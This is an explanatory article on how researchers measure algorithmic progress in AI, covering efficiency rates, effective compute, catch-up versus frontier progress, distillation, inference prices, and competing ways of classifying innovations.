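# Algorithmic progress in AI: cheaper old capabilities and newly possible ones

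## What estimates of algorithmic progress hold fixed

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in the methods developers use to build AI systems, such as network designs and training procedures, as opposed to growth in the hardware those systems run on. Most measurements also include improvements in training data, since outsiders can rarely separate these from improvements in methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, says that algorithmic advances let developers achieve more with the same amount of computation and that "they can also enable qualitatively new capabilities".

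Almost every published rate of algorithmic progress measures efficiency. Researchers pick a level of performance, work out how much computation an early model and a later model each needed to reach it, and convert the ratio into a factor per year. A factor of 3 means a developer can match last year's result with a third of last year's computation. This method works poorly for a system that does something no earlier system could do, because there is no earlier model to compare it with.

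### Compute and scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Counts for language models have traditionally covered mostly pre-training, the initial run in which the model adjusts its parameters (its internal numerical weights) to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. A standard approximation for pre-training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens uses about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good answers. Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model uses each time someone runs it on a task.

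The convention of measuring algorithmic progress by training compute goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They chose training compute over inference compute because they cared more about which systems could be produced than about the cost of running them. They also made a rough check of inference in image recognition and found that efficiency improved at a similar pace, doubling about every 15 months.

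Researchers also need to measure capability, which they can do in several ways. The oldest measure for language models is prediction loss. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is lower the more probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Papers often report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Loss changes smoothly as models improve, but it is hard to connect a small drop in loss with anything a user would notice. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, are closer to what users care about, but each is useful only for a limited period. A hard benchmark gives every early model a score near zero and an easy one gives every recent model a score near 100%, which hides real differences between models.

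Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and modeled the score as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks lets two models share a scale even if nobody ever gave them the same test. The assumption that one number can describe a model is false, as the paper concedes (Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on a visual one), but it predicts most benchmark scores fairly well.

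Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mid-September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that combining so much makes the index harder to interpret, since nothing outside the scale corresponds to a point on it.

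### The capability-compute curve

Picture a graph with training compute along the bottom, on a scale where each step multiplies the compute by ten, and capability up the side. Take one method, meaning one architecture with one training procedure and one recipe for the data, and train it at several budgets. The results trace a rising curve. On the combined index of Ho, Denain and colleagues the curve is close to a straight line:

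$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the slope, and $b$ captures the quality of the method. They estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, comparing only models within a generation so that the method stayed the same. The average was 0.168. At that slope, ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this index and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

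A better method raises $b$. On the graph the line moves up or, equivalently, moves to the left. Suppose that a developer spends $10^{25}$ FLOP on an old method and gets a model with a score of 2.00, and that someone then finds a method that is five times as efficient. The developer can train a new model to the old score of 2.00 for $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a fifth of the budget. Or the developer can spend the full $10^{25}$ again and reach

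$$2.00 + 0.168 \times \ln 5 \approx 2.27,$$

which is about a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. To get to 2.27 with the old method would have taken $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

The same factor of five describes both choices, but the evidence for each is different. Anyone can check the reduction in compute, because models that score 2.00 exist under both methods. If $10^{25}$ FLOP was the largest run that anyone had attempted, the old method's $5 \times 10^{25}$ is an extrapolation, and no system may have reached 2.27 before. Using one factor for both choices also requires the two lines to be parallel. If the new method's line is steeper, its advantage grows with compute (a scale-dependent gain), and a factor measured at one amount of compute will be wrong at another.

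### Effective compute and the run that nobody did

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. In the example, the developer who spends $10^{25}$ FLOP on the new method has an effective compute of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP relative to the old method.

Hernandez and Brown asked how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than it would have been to scale up the models of 2012 until they reached the same capability. Their definition of scaling up allows more compute, a bigger network to go with it, enough extra data to avoid overfitting (a model memorizing its training examples) and some tuning, but no cleverer ideas. They first considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer.

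Hernandez and Brown measured the efficiency gain by training a series of later networks and counting the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute, which is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Even as a measurement, the figure depends somewhat on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the gain would have been 30 times if its creators had stopped there.

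"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. It multiplies a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency by a roughly 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs. The paper calls this part more speculative than the rest, understandably, because it measures the 25-fold gain at AlexNet's level of accuracy and then applies it to systems far beyond that level, such as the game-playing programs of 2018. Nobody trained a 2012 network with 300,000 times the compute, so nobody knows how well it would have done.

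Any estimate of effective compute depends on how the old method would have performed at a scale where nobody tried it. Records of existing models are little help, since they don't include, for example, a GPT-4 trained with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Experiments can provide a partial answer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modeling before transformers. They fitted a curve to each architecture's results and extended both curves to 2023 budgets of about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Combined with the gains from other innovations, this gave an efficiency gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. Their largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, which is tiny by 2023 standards. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better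 than their curve implies if thoroughly tuned at every size, which would shrink the gain. Transformers have had years of such tuning, while there is little research on scaling LSTMs.

### Twelve years of language models

Most later work starts from the historical estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected published results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and added 25 new evaluations. It used perplexity on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. Researchers had reported perplexity on these for long enough to compare recurrent networks with modern transformers. The analysis needed each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, and all four were available for about 231 models.

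They did not compare models in pairs. They began with a known scaling law, in which loss falls as the parameters $N$ and the training tokens $D$ increase:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. They then replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a model from 2022 behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than a model of the same size from 2016. Fitting the equation shows how fast the effective quantities grew. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two growth rates add. With invented numbers, if better methods halved the parameters needed every 24 months and the data needed every 12, they would halve the compute needed every 8.

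The estimated compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction by a factor of a little under 3 per year. If compute is held fixed instead, a year of such progress lowers perplexity by about 10%.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their method. Labs adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects on the loss statistically. The separate rates for parameters and data were too noisy to be statistically significant, and only the combined rate was significant. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of around 22,000 times, but no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain close to that, presumably because nobody in 2014 was training language models with enormous budgets. They also tried the simpler approach of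 measuring how quickly the compute needed to match a given model fell. It halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, another large model of 2019, so the choice of target alone changed the estimate by a factor of 2.5. The study covers only pre-training, so it deliberately excludes gains from fine-tuning, prompting techniques or search added to a finished model.

### Where the estimates stood in 2026

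Newer work gives faster rates and, if anything, wider error bars. Ho, Denain and colleagues repeated the exercise on their combined index, leaving out models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing by the slope and exponentiating gives $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$, so the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold each year. Equivalently, at constant compute, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year. The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. With the slope from the Llama 2 models the yearly factor is 4, and with the slope from Llama 3.1 it is 20, a discrepancy they could not explain.

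In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that the training compute needed for the same capability falls about 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This is his own figure, not an official Epoch estimate, and he said it might change. It is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, and to count improvements in data as well as algorithms. Estimates of catch-up progress, which measures how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls, can be higher, up to about 60-fold per year in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

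The interval is wide partly because companies seldom publish training compute, and there is too little public data on post-training to establish a reliable trend. Small samples can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Annualized, that is a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million. The statistical approach has a different weakness. Ho's own 2024 model incorrectly assumes that all labs at a given date are equally good at making models, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the measured rate up to nine times slower.

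Ho still thinks "several times per year" is a safe estimate, partly because quite different approaches lead to the same estimate and partly because of individual cases. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

How much of this progress is algorithmic is a separate dispute. Ho suspects that most of it comes from better data. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025, and its results point the same way, at least on what it calls a naive interpretation. The distinction doesn't affect calculations of effective compute, since a cleaner dataset moves the curve to the left just as a better optimizer does.

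All of these figures, from the 44 for AlexNet to the 10 a year for 2026, measure how much less compute is needed to reach a performance level that some model had already attained. Measuring that fall directly requires at least two models at about the same level. Pooling many levels in a statistical model avoids this requirement, but every data point is still a score that some existing model achieved. When GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on Epoch's index, no other model had scored that high. There was at most one compute figure for that level, so no efficiency gain could be calculated until a second model reached it.

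## Catching up with an old capability and advancing the frontier

Once a second model matches GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, researchers will be able to measure how much cheaper that level has become, but not how much of Astra's lead over earlier models came from better methods rather than a larger training run. Aaron Scher, who produced the 60-fold estimate for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI), treats the two as separate rates.

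Catch-up progress is the rate at which it gets cheaper to match an earlier model. It affects how soon a capability reaches developers with small budgets. Frontier progress is the rise in the best attainable capability due to better methods, for a given growth in compute. It matters more for forecasting what happens if AI systems take over AI research, because research effort could then grow much faster than the supply of chips.

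Researchers can measure catch-up progress from each model's release date, score and estimated training compute. To measure frontier progress, they also need to know what the old methods would have achieved with the new budget. Nobody has done that training run, which is also why effective compute is hard to estimate. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Both larger training runs and better methods contributed to that rise, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

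Scher expects catch-up and frontier progress to happen at different rates, though he isn't certain which is faster. Followers can copy a leader's methods and train on its outputs, which speeds catch-up. But if extra compute improves frontier models less and less, a better method there replaces an enormous amount of compute. He doubts that returns diminish as steeply on practical tasks as on prediction loss.

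### Scher's method

Scher took his capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In late 2025 the index averaged ten benchmarks. He set a threshold every 5 points from 5 to 65. At each threshold, he took the models that scored at least that much and kept only those that had used less training compute than every such model released earlier. He then fitted a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of their training compute against time. If the line falls by $s$ a year, the compute needed for that score falls by a factor of $10^s$ a year.

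The compute figures came from Epoch AI's database, with some corrections of his own, and he used only estimates that Epoch rated "confident" or "likely". These are the nine thresholds that counted toward his weighted average:

| Score threshold | Period covered | Models on the fitted line | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 3 | 70× |
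| 15 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |

Scher gave no weight to the thresholds 50, 55 and 60 because only two models define the line at each. The median across all twelve thresholds with a line is a 16-fold reduction in the compute needed per year, or a halving about every three months. The weighted mean is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60, or a halving every two months. He chose the weights by judgment, giving less to the lowest scores.

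Leaving out the threshold of 45 lowers the weighted mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The estimate for that threshold starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute, and Scher himself points out that nobody improved algorithms by an order of magnitude in that week.

The lowest rows have a different problem. GPT-4 scores 21.5 and is the first model in the dataset to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo have no compute estimate. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts from much more compute than that score required, which makes the later fall look steeper.

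Underestimates of compute also affect the result more than overestimates do. The method keeps the model with the lowest estimated compute at each capability level, so an estimate that is much too low pulls the trend line down, while a model whose estimate is too high usually drops out. Scher's early drafts gave a rate of around 200-fold a year until he found what he believes were mistaken estimates for two small models.

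Weighing this analysis against earlier work, Scher expects catch-up progress of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which is lower than his headline result. Epoch AI records that Ho, Denain and colleagues had done nearly the same analysis on their own combined index and got a central estimate of 10-fold, with individual results from 2 to 400. They considered the method too unreliable to use for their main estimate. Scher thought this was unfair, since their main estimate relies on a slope from only 12 Llama models.

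### Two Qwen models

As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family that came out about 7.5 months apart. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. Allowing a generous 10% for post-training, its compute was about

$$1.1 \times 6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Its successor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of the network for each token. It uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so each training token takes much less compute. Scher estimates its training compute at $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, an eleventh of its predecessor's.

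The newer model still scores higher in its "thinking" mode, where it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. An eleven-fold saving in 7.5 months comes to about 46-fold a year, a little below Scher's weighted mean. He also found that the base versions of both models, before post-training, were very close in ability, although on a different set of benchmarks. This suggests that most of the saving was already present after pre-training, and that reasoning training then lifted the small model above the large one. This is one pair of models, and Scher picked it partly because both were near the efficiency frontier at release.

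The smaller model costs more to use. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, roughly seven times the 8.5 million that Qwen2.5-72B wrote. At prices Scher considered representative, the full set of tests cost about $38 on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one. At Alibaba's own, higher price, the newer model's total would be $151. Scher suspects that the newer model is still cheaper per token for the company running it. This kind of catch-up greatly benefits a developer with a small training budget but may not benefit a customer who pays by the token.

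### The dispute with Rohin Shah

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected first to the starting points. The two steepest lines in the table, at 25 and 45, start with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 respectively. Shah thought the developers of both had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a huge improvement. He suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

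Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. When any single model was dropped from the line at 45, the fall was still more than 3,000-fold a year. Shah accepted that he had been wrong to think the two models drove the result, but he thought the drop in the mean was large for what was probably the effect of Grok 3 alone. He said he trusted the median more.

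Shah's objection about reliability is harder to answer. Even when Scher restricted the data to the most confident compute estimates, the results ranged from 1.15-fold a year at one threshold to 19,400-fold at another. Shah argued that a method this sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter can't support much of a conclusion. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to distrust any particular figure, which is why his own interval is so wide, and that even the lower results mostly exceed the threefold annual rate he used to believe. He seems right that the data are hard to reconcile with a threefold rate, but they do little to distinguish a tenfold rate from a sixtyfold one.

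Shah also thought the estimates were too high as a measure of catch-up as he defines it. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training. Scher accepted the points about benchmarks but not the one about reasoning training, which he compared to the arrival of the transformer. He counts a new training method that gets more from the same compute as algorithmic progress.

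Shah and Scher disagree about how much inference costs matter. Shah argued that researchers tracked training compute because it was a good proxy for what a capability costs, and that it stopped being one when reasoning models moved much of the cost to inference. Scher was thinking mainly about dangerous uses, for which inference is cheap relative to the budgets of the people involved. He cited an experiment in which language models produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each. Shah agreed that $24 wouldn't stop anyone, but thought that running costs do matter for the work models are currently useful for, when it is done with a good scaffold. Both positions are reasonable, and readers concerned with misuse should probably use different numbers from readers concerned with commercial competition.

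### Two forecasts that nobody can easily score

Scher offered to bet on his estimate. Shah declined because bets take too much time to arrange and settle, and published a forecast instead. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute. Scher and Shah each forecast the least compute used to train any model that would reach 65 by 29 September 2026.

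| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | Implied fall over the year | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 20× | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | about 13× | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ |

Shah said he expects this target to overstate true catch-up progress, so he believes the true rate is somewhat lower than his forecast implies. The two forecasts are so close that a single result could hardly have shown which was better, though it could have shown that both were wrong.

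The date has passed and nobody appears to have published a result. The main obstacle is that the index has changed. In December 2025, the month Scher published his forecast, Artificial Analysis retired the version that both men used, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The replacement is deliberately harder, so a score of 65 no longer means what it did. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that top models scored 50 or below on the new scale, against 73 on the old one. By 29 September 2026 only three of the original ten tests were still in the index, one of them in a revised form, and the next version, in October, dropped those three as well.

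Some small models of 2026 may well be good enough. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this model, with 27 billion parameters, scored within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Assuming Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters on every token, it would match Shah's central forecast only if it had trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens. With the 18 trillion that Qwen2.5 used, it would have needed $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, above both intervals. To settle the question, someone would have to run the 2026 candidates through the ten old tests and find credible estimates of their training compute.

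### Why distillation helps followers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. DistilBERT, an early example, is a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

The compute saved by distillation should not be counted as effective compute. Suppose the best model in the world took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and a second developer matches it with $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by training on its outputs. Catch-up progress is fivefold. If a better architecture had produced the same saving, the developer could use the full $10^{25}$ FLOP to train a model better than any before. Distillation reduces the compute needed only for capabilities up to the teacher's, because beyond that there is no stronger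 model to learn from. The fivefold saving also depends on the $10^{25}$ FLOP used to train the first model, which the usual accounting leaves out of the second model's total.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. These companies can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho argues that only invention could put them ahead, although getting close makes it easier to overtake later. Copying methods can be fast. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of the release of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, even though few details were public. Its average accuracy score was about 80%, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

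Evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models using only about 4 billion tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%, against 71.5% for R1 itself. To match the distilled models' scores, an ordinary model would need several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times as much on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ho distrusts figures that vary so much between benchmarks. He guesses that distillation saves several-fold, probably less than tenfold, when the model keeps a broad range of abilities. He adds that distillation alone is unlikely to be enough for reasoning, because a model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error.

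The record since January 2026 is consistent with followers moving quickly but remaining behind the frontier. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Many factors besides distillation affect that gap, including how much compute each side has.

Leading companies can distill their own models too. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5, a larger model. In such cases, the released model may look like a large efficiency gain at the frontier even though some of its capability came from a more expensive model.

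Whether an estimate should include distilled models depends on which rate it is meant to measure. Scher includes them because followers will in practice use whatever models they can get. Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out of their main estimate, but including them made little difference, perhaps because companies rarely disclose distillation and some distilled models were in the data all along. Gundlach's comparison in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is much stricter. It holds both the data and model size fixed, which leaves no room for learning from a stronger model's outputs, and finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year.

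### What the prices show

Prices offer a separate check on catch-up, this time for the cost of using a model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. They then estimated how the cost of running a benchmark changed over time for a given score:

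$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\, t.$$

The logit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, $t$ is time, and $\beta_2$ gives the yearly change in price. The analysis focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, was 4.7-fold, but it came from 13 data points and its interval includes price increases.

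Part of any fall in price comes from competition and better chips. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, because many companies can host them, which should keep profit margins thin. They then removed the yearly improvement in hardware. The remaining fall in price was a little over threefold a year on both benchmarks where they had enough data. This figure includes gains from distillation and better training data. It also depends on which models are counted. When they included every open-weight model on GPQA Diamond, the adjusted figure was 0.85, meaning no measurable progress. They think many of those models were built for other goals, such as speed.

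Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest. Scher regards these trends as a small reason to lower his own estimate, although the price of running a model isn't directly comparable to the compute needed to train it.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the top score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new top-scoring model costs ten times as much to run.

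Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant cost. On GPQA Diamond, progress among the price-competitive models was about half as fast after controlling for the cost of running the benchmark. Some of the gains that look like better methods therefore came with higher spending on inference. Most of the yearly gains on the mathematics and software benchmarks remained after the same adjustment, possibly because developers raised those scores through reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

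## Which innovations make a capability cheaper and which make it possible

Catch-up rates measure every innovation as a saving in compute. That suits a better optimizer, which lets a developer train the same model with fewer operations, but it is an odd way to describe the change that let chatbots accept photographs. Several writers have tried to separate innovations that reduce the compute needed for an existing capability from those that make a new one possible, but they often classify the same innovation differently.

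### Competing classifications

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, asked who benefits when training gets cheaper. In their model, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and a fixed budget buys a better model each year (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips had improved too. If capability is plotted against spending instead of compute, both effects come from one shift of the curve, read leftward for access and upward for performance. Pilz and colleagues therefore don't separate innovations that cut costs from innovations that improve performance. Every innovation does both, except on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten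 digits have been above 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better methods there can do little except cut costs.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, distinguish efficiency improvements from capability improvements. An efficiency improvement lets a new system use less compute to do roughly what earlier systems did. A capability improvement lets it do something they couldn't do at all, or do the same things more competently. The second half of that definition is very broad, since any rise in a test score qualifies. They admit that the distinction is fuzzy, because a developer who saves training compute can use the saving to train a larger and more capable model. After GPT-3.5, OpenAI released both GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper version of it, and GPT-4, which was mostly a better one. Eth and Davidson think capability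 improvements matter more, because most of AI's growing economic importance over the past decade came from abilities that earlier systems lacked.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes ideas that "shift the curve" from paradigm shifts. The first kind gives the same result for less money, and he calls the factor saved a "compute multiplier". He says leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10, and spend the savings on smarter models. A paradigm shift changes what developers scale up, or adds a new kind of training to scale. From 2020 to 2023, companies mainly scaled pre-training on internet text. In 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason in steps.

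Amodei applied the distinction to two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek-V3 was a conventional pre-trained model with clever engineering, including a more extreme mixture-of-experts design, so it shifted the curve. R1 added reasoning training to V3. The public paid far more attention to R1, but Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation, because R1 essentially replicated what OpenAI had already done with o1 and was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed. Reasoning training was still a paradigm shift by his definition, but by the time a second company adopted it, the main question was already cost.

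Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed a similar split in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays. He uses "algorithmic efficiency" for improvements that give a better base model (the model after pre-training) for the same compute. He uses "unhobbling" for improvements that get more out of a base model, such as training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools, longer context and scaffolds (software that manages a model's tools, memory and steps). For example, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested versions of GPT-4 built on the same base model on a set of agentic tasks. The base model alone scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later post-training, tools and scaffolding raised this to nearly 40%.

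Aschenbrenner's categories are usually easy to apply because they depend on where in the process an innovation acts. It is harder to tell whether unhobbling makes anything possible in the stronger sense, since he describes it as unlocking abilities that the base model already has. He also says that these gains are hard to measure on the same scale as compute, but he gives conversions for some of them, such as more than a hundredfold for human feedback.

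### Byrnes's five categories

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a longer list in February 2026. He wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* quickly and says that he has no experience of training language models, but he revised it heavily after comments from people who know more. His categories are:

- changes to the core learning algorithm, such as network designs and optimizers, which he guesses have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018 apart from the transformer itself;
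- techniques that make long inputs practical;
- optimizations for particular hardware and training setups, which have a ceiling because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity;
- improvements in data, including distillation and material written by paid experts;
- changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", including training on human feedback, reasoning, multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text), and tools and interfaces.

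Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model built by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy put its training cost at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a reduction of roughly 600 times. Byrnes suggested that hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, optimizations 2.5 and data 8. He chose these factors, which multiply to 600, to show that his account could fit the total, and did not measure them. The fifth category contributes nothing, because nanochat can match GPT-2 without holding a conversation or processing images.

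A commenter objected that most of the fifth category can be quantified. A small model trained with human feedback or reinforcement learning can match a larger base model, so one can calculate how much compute these methods save. The same commenter wrote that reinforcement learning had made advanced mathematics and programming possible when they were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Byrnes replied that he hadn't meant to play down these innovations. He was disputing two published rates of efficiency progress, from Epoch AI and Amodei, and didn't think either covered them. Epoch's rate came from perplexity, and Amodei discussed reasoning training separately from his compute multipliers. The commenter accepted the point about Amodei but still wanted to count much of the paradigm shift as algorithmic progress.

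### Three tests

These classifications run several questions together. It helps to separate them and put each to the same innovations:

- The unlimited-compute test asks whether the old method could have produced the result with as much compute as it needed.
- The budget test asks whether the old method could have produced it with any budget that developers had at the time.
- The user test asks whether people can now use AI for a kind of task that they couldn't use it for before.

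Under the budget test, a capability-unlocking advance is an innovation whose main value is a performance level or task that earlier methods did not reach at any compute actually used. In the table, "cheaper" means the old method could have done the same, and "possible" means it couldn't.

| Innovation | Unlimited compute | Budgets of the day | New kind of task for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | Cheaper, unless the LSTM's curve levels off | Cheaper in 2017, possible by 2023 | Not at first |
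| Chinchilla correction | Cheaper | Cheaper | No |
| Mixture of experts | Cheaper | Cheaper | No |
| Distillation | Cheaper | Cheaper for the field, possible for some small developers | Only where the large model can't run |
| Training on human feedback | Unclear | Cheaper for a small model, possible for the largest | Yes |
| Image input | Possible | Possible | Yes |

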